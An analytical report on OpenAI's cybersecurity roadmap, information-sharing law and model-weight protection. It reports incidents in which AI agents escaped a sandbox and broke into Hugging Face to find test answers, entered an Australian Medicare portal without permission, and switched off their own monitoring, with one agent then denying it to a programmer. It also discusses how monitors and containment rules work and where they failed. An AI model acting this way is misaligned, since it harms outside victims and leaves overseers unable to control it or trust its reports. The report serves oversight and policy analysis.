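The duty on users is harder to design. A large bank can prove that it patches its systems, but a village water utility with no security staff might break the law, and a fine would leave it with less money for repairs. OpenAI acknowledges that underfunded maintenance is one of the old problems governments need to address. A sensible law would probably start with developers and hosts, and fund small operators before setting deadlines for them.

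OpenAI would benefit from some of these rules, because it can afford to comply more easily than a small rival. But the rules would bind OpenAI too, and outsiders could check compliance with them more easily than they can check most of the roadmap's promises. OpenAI still needs governments to agree. In the June executive order, the administration relied on voluntary cooperation and promised not to burden AI companies with regulation, so OpenAI's blueprint calls for more than the administration was then willing to impose.

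### Antitrust, liability and secrecy

Until such duties exist, sharing is voluntary, and companies' lawyers have reasons to advise against it. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Suppose OpenAI told its rivals that it had banned a small security firm for suspicious activity, and they all turned the firm away. If the suspicion was wrong, the firm could claim the labs had conspired to keep it out of the market. Sharing the address of a server used in an attack is much less risky than sharing an opinion about a customer.

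The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces these risks in the United States by protecting companies from some lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they exchange technical signs of an attack or details of a vulnerability for security purposes. Congress did not write it for agreements between AI labs about whom to admit or when to release a model.

Gold Eagle relies on the same law's protections. When the programme started, Cybersecurity Dive reported that Congress had extended them only until the end of September, while the administration wanted ten more years. A company is unlikely to build a permanent data-sharing system if Congress renews the protections for only a few months at a time. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former security chief at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, said that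 getting industry to take part could be one of the programme's biggest challenges.

Receiving information can create a liability too. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) advises banks to watch whether regulators start to incorporate Gold Eagle's output into their expectations of banks. A bank that ignored a warning might then have to explain itself to its supervisors. That could speed up repairs but also make a bank with many unfixed flaws less keen to join.

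The most difficult obstacle is keeping shared information secret, because what defenders most need to share is also what attackers most want. Moussouris called a central store of unpatched flaws "a juicy target for adversaries", since hackers could break into one database instead of more than a thousand separate projects. SC Media noted at the launch that the administration had not explained how it would protect sensitive data. Gold Eagle could reduce the danger by leaving full technical details with each maintainer and keeping only what it needs to warn the right people, but its analysts would then find it harder to confirm that a reported flaw was real.

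## Protecting OpenAI's own models and systems

OpenAI's cyber-permissive models would tempt hackers, as would a central store of unpatched flaws. The roadmap's third pillar is about keeping those models from people who would misuse them. Controlled acceleration depends on this, because OpenAI cannot monitor or cut off a thief who has copied a model's weights.

### Thieves, copiers and insiders

OpenAI wants to protect its models, their weights and the "operational knowledge" around them, which presumably includes what its staff know about making a model good at hacking. The pillar covers five threats:

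| Threat | What could happen | What OpenAI said it was doing |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | A thief runs the model with no vetting or monitoring | Tightening access, separating sensitive systems from the rest, monitoring more closely |
| Distillation | A rival trains a copy on the model's answers | Nothing specific to this threat |
| Insiders | An employee, or someone using an employee's account, leaks a model or secrets | Limiting access to staff who need it, controlling administrators' powers, looking for unusual activity, keeping records for investigators |
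| Supply-chain compromise | An attacker tampers with software or hardware before OpenAI installs it | Improving software and hardware supply-chain security, with no details |
| Flaws in open-source software | One flaw in a popular library exposes everyone who uses it | Supporting maintainers and helping to find and fix flaws |

OpenAI also said it was using its own models to find flaws in its code and suspicious activity on its network. It promised that outside organisations would stress-test its defences.

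Most of these measures keep intruders out of OpenAI's internal systems. They do little against distillation, because an ordinary customer can copy the model by asking many questions and keeping the answers. The customer monitoring under the fourth pillar is a more relevant defence.

### The distillation campaign

On September 30 OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an actual case of this threat, an attempt to extract its models' "protected reasoning". This is the internal record a model produces as it works through a task. Customers normally see only the final answer, but the record can help a rival reproduce skills that the answers alone would not reveal. OpenAI traced the earliest activity to the first week of July and said the operators had not broken its encryption, entered a database or directly accessed stored conversations.

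OpenAI blamed part of the campaign on people associated with the Chinese company Moonshot AI but offered no hard evidence, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026). NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), released the same month, accuses Moonshot and five other companies of extracting billions of tokens from GPT and other American models since at least late 2024. This accusation makes OpenAI's attribution more plausible but doesn't prove it.

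The agencies add that distillation saves these companies a lot of time and money. It therefore shortens the lead OpenAI wants defenders to use. A copied model may also comply with requests that the original would refuse.

### What the pillar leaves out

Each of the five threats comes from a person who steals a model, tampers with something or betrays the company. The fourth pillar adds customers who misuse a model. In the roadmap, OpenAI never discusses one of its models breaking into a system that nobody told it to attack.

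OpenAI's internal safety rules, where it could argue this subject belongs, also needed work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting them in August and that most of the text dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical.

The omission matters because the roadmap encourages governments and hospitals to use these models on sensitive systems. Unlike a thief, an agent starts inside the system, with permission to run programs. It may also refuse fewer requests than the public version while its hacking skills are being tested. Seven weeks after OpenAI published the roadmap, an agent broke into a government website.

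### The Medicare portal

Early on June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public Australian website with figures on health spending and drug subsidies. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of messages released to parliament, reports that the agent's task was to research medical spending. The agent lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from another government health body, it turned to the Medicare site and retrieved both public and non-public data.

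The direct harm was small. According to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), the government said the agent had not accessed personal information, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the data "not particularly sensitive". Officials closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems, so the researchers who used the portal were probably the most affected.

The delay in reporting the breach did more damage to OpenAI's reputation. Its security team had recorded the breach by August 12, during a review of billions of past test and training runs. OpenAI did not email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until September 10, and it used an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff did not see the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office did not hear about the breach until nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Prime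 Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on September 24, about 14 weeks after the break-in.

The Australian government was therefore responsible for some of the delay, and its inquiry is also looking at why its own agencies had not noticed the intrusion. But OpenAI took about four weeks to pass on what it already knew about its own agent, even though the roadmap calls for governments and companies to share threat information faster. Australia was already a TAC partner, so the company presumably had better contacts there than a public inbox.

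Albanese said the inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. Information Age reports that the breach also strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

### Hugging Face

The July incident was more serious. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on several models to test how well they could hack. Agents running on the models escaped an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and then into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this activity to an internal research model that the company never meant to release.

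The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents were supposed to work alone, but they discussed tasks with one another, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198. Most agents already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the test also checked how they had obtained it, so they continued the attack for days without improving their scores.

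Hugging Face suffered the most harm. The agents ran commands on dozens of its servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also copied some private test material into a public dataset. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the agents had also used accounts on four other online services, but said the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

Hugging Face noticed the attack, contained it, reported it to law enforcement and told the public on July 16, before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and staff linked it to the attack the next day. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, as saying he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

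OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using the internet and communicating in ways it should not have been able to. In early July agents caused an outage in an internal service, but the people handling it did not understand what the earlier signs meant, and testing resumed within days. OpenAI also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had not used it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

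These failures are also relevant to what the third pillar did promise. In April OpenAI said it was separating its sensitive systems more strictly and improving monitoring in its research environment. In July agents gained administrator control of a group of research computers, and the alert came 11 days after they had regained internet access. A skilled human intruder might have behaved differently but could have exploited the same weaknesses.

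### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

On October 20 OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which AI agents disabled their monitoring during internal coding work, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). On October 3 an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol switched off security alerts while repairing a testing system. It had instructions not to send messages on the company's chat app. Three days later, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra was reusing code from a different project and took out the part that monitored it. It then denied this to the programmer.

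OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. It could not yet say whether the agents had followed their instructions too eagerly or tended to avoid being monitored. Clearer instructions might solve the first problem but not the second.

OpenAI did not rank the incidents among its most severe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026), and no harm to anyone outside the company has been reported. The public heard about them within 17 days, much sooner than about the Medicare breach. Between the two cases, OpenAI had introduced a framework for tracking and disclosing such behaviour. Prompt disclosure was also easier this time because there was no outside victim.

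### The security sprint

OpenAI has responded partly by repairing its own systems. In what it called a code red, it had more than 250 people use its newest cyber models to find and fix flaws. OpenAI's *The Defense Factory* reports that they covered more than 100 service areas and resolved 53 urgent or high-priority problems on the first day.

Much of the work was the same kind of administrative work that slows down hospitals and cities. OpenAI had to find out which team was responsible for each system, and early attempts depended on staff knowing whom to ask. Once OpenAI had given its agents better records, teams accepted 90.6% of the problems sent to them. Reviewers also found that 37% of the findings were duplicates.

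The sprint is the best evidence that OpenAI has kept its promise to use its models on its own defences. It also helps against stray agents, a danger missing from the roadmap, because fixing an internal flaw stops both them and thieves from exploiting it. But OpenAI cautions that a problem marked as completed has not necessarily had its fix independently verified. The company has also raised its bug bounties, the rewards it pays outsiders for reporting flaws.

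### The training pauses and the containment rules

In August, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to test the security of its research systems and moved staff to safety work.

In a second pause, from September 20 to October 1, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the pause followed the disclosure that some agents had exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks but which OpenAI's head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar".

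Three days before training resumed, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out guidelines for the evidence a developer should have before continuing such a run. A full safety case, as used in aviation and nuclear power, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptable. OpenAI calls safety cases for AI training an aspiration, so it resumed training before it had a finished standard for deciding when training was safe.

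The October incidents began two days after the pause ended. They happened in coding work rather than training, so a longer training pause might not have prevented them.

OpenAI published more permanent rules on November 18 in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers research, use by its own staff and release to customers. The Japanese news report 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) gives the main terms:

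- Training takes place without an internet connection.
- If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically.
- For research jobs, OpenAI can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

The first rule is a smaller change than it sounds, because the July test did not give the models direct internet access either. The automatic stop is more useful because it allows for isolation failing.

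The 35 seconds are counted from the order to stop, so they leave out the time between the misconduct and that order. Under a rule OpenAI introduced in August, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If they take the full half hour, an agent could keep running for a little over 30 minutes after the alert. In July, the longest delay came before the alert. A fast off switch would have shortened that incident only if monitoring had spotted the problem sooner, and the October agents had interfered with that kind of monitoring.

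eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing needed for closer supervision at about 20% during development. OpenAI told reporters that it would not pass the cost of monitoring directly to customers. A company under pressure to release its next model will still be tempted to save that 20%, so outsiders need a way to check that the monitors stay on.

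### What outsiders have checked

Most of the evidence about the incidents and the response comes from OpenAI. In early December the division appears to be as follows:

| Subject | What outsiders have examined | What depends on OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare breach | Services Australia confirmed the flaw, and the government released its correspondence | What the agent was trying to do, and how OpenAI discovered the breach |
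| Hugging Face | Hugging Face published a 23-page account of the attack. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour | The warnings that staff missed, and the absence of harm to OpenAI's customers |
| Distillation campaign | Three US agencies described similar activity by Chinese companies | The details of this campaign and most of the case against people linked to Moonshot |
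| Weakened monitoring | No published check | Both incidents and the similar cases |
| Security sprint | No published check | The number of staff, problems and fixes |
| November rules | Outside assessors have begun work on safeguards and monitoring | Whether the rules work in practice |

The Hugging Face case has had the most scrutiny, partly because people in the industry demanded it. On July 24, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives wanted more details and that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. The report came out on August 26, alongside the one by METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI also had the security company CrowdStrike check its understanding of the events, but CrowdStrike was advising OpenAI. Forlini (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

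Outside evaluators can find problems with OpenAI's models, as a test by AISI showed. On August 3, nine days after the test began, AISI told OpenAI about 19 events in which models had gone beyond the limits of a simulated hacking exercise. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 17 involved another company's models. AISI had turned off some of the usual filters and allowed internet access, but it had told the models which systems to leave alone.

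OpenAI began a more regular form of outside checking in November, when *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangement has rules for on-site work, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. These assessors could find out whether OpenAI's monitors run on every risky test. But the roadmap promised a different kind of work, outside testing of defences against theft and insiders, and OpenAI does not appear to have published the results of any such test.

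### Can OpenAI distribute these models safely?

Critics can argue that a company that can't control its own agents should not decide who else gets powerful hacking tools. At Hugging Face and in Australia, OpenAI's agents broke Daybreak's rule against testing systems without permission, a violation for which a customer could lose access.

Fortune (2026) reported on July 25 that some experts went further, saying the Hugging Face incident might mean OpenAI had already crossed a red line in its Preparedness Framework. Under the framework, if a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has specified good enough safeguards. A model can reach that level by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Cyber, which it rates Critical, so it presumably believes its safeguards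 now meet the condition. The framework is voluntary, and OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met.

OpenAI's best argument in its own defence is that the agents in the two breaches were not the product its customers use. It later repeated the kind of test that led to the Hugging Face attack, this time with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, and the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. Some agents had also refused to join the July attack. This evidence is reassuring about ChatGPT, but less so about Daybreak Red, whose specialised models refuse less often.

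Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that models reached real organisations' systems during testing, eWeek reports, so neither rival has a clearly better record than OpenAI. A government that rejected OpenAI on these grounds would have to ask the same questions of other suppliers.

OpenAI draws a different lesson, that defenders need strong models first because models will soon be able to do this for criminals. It repeated this argument in its October blueprint. The July attack supports the prediction about criminals, since the agents found and exploited unknown flaws in real systems with no person directing the attack, and an attacker with a similar model could do the same on purpose.

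Although his company was the victim, Delangue agreed that defenders need tools, and he called for every defender to have wide access to AI in OpenAI's first statement on the incident. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to TAC afterwards. Delangue also wanted OpenAI to publish the details of the attack and contribute $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

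But Hugging Face did not have TAC when it needed help. By the time OpenAI got in touch, Hugging Face had already begun to contain the attack and work out what had happened, using open-source models on its own systems. The case is good evidence that defenders benefit from AI, but weaker evidence that they need access to OpenAI's restricted models. Most organisations have far less AI expertise than Hugging Face and might have struggled to do the same.

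Both arguments can be right, because defenders can need strong models whether or not OpenAI can be trusted to supply them safely. Governments that buy Daybreak could address part of the trust problem with a contract term requiring OpenAI to notify a named security official within, say, 72 hours of learning that one of its agents had entered their systems. Under that rule, Australia would have heard about the Medicare breach by mid-August.
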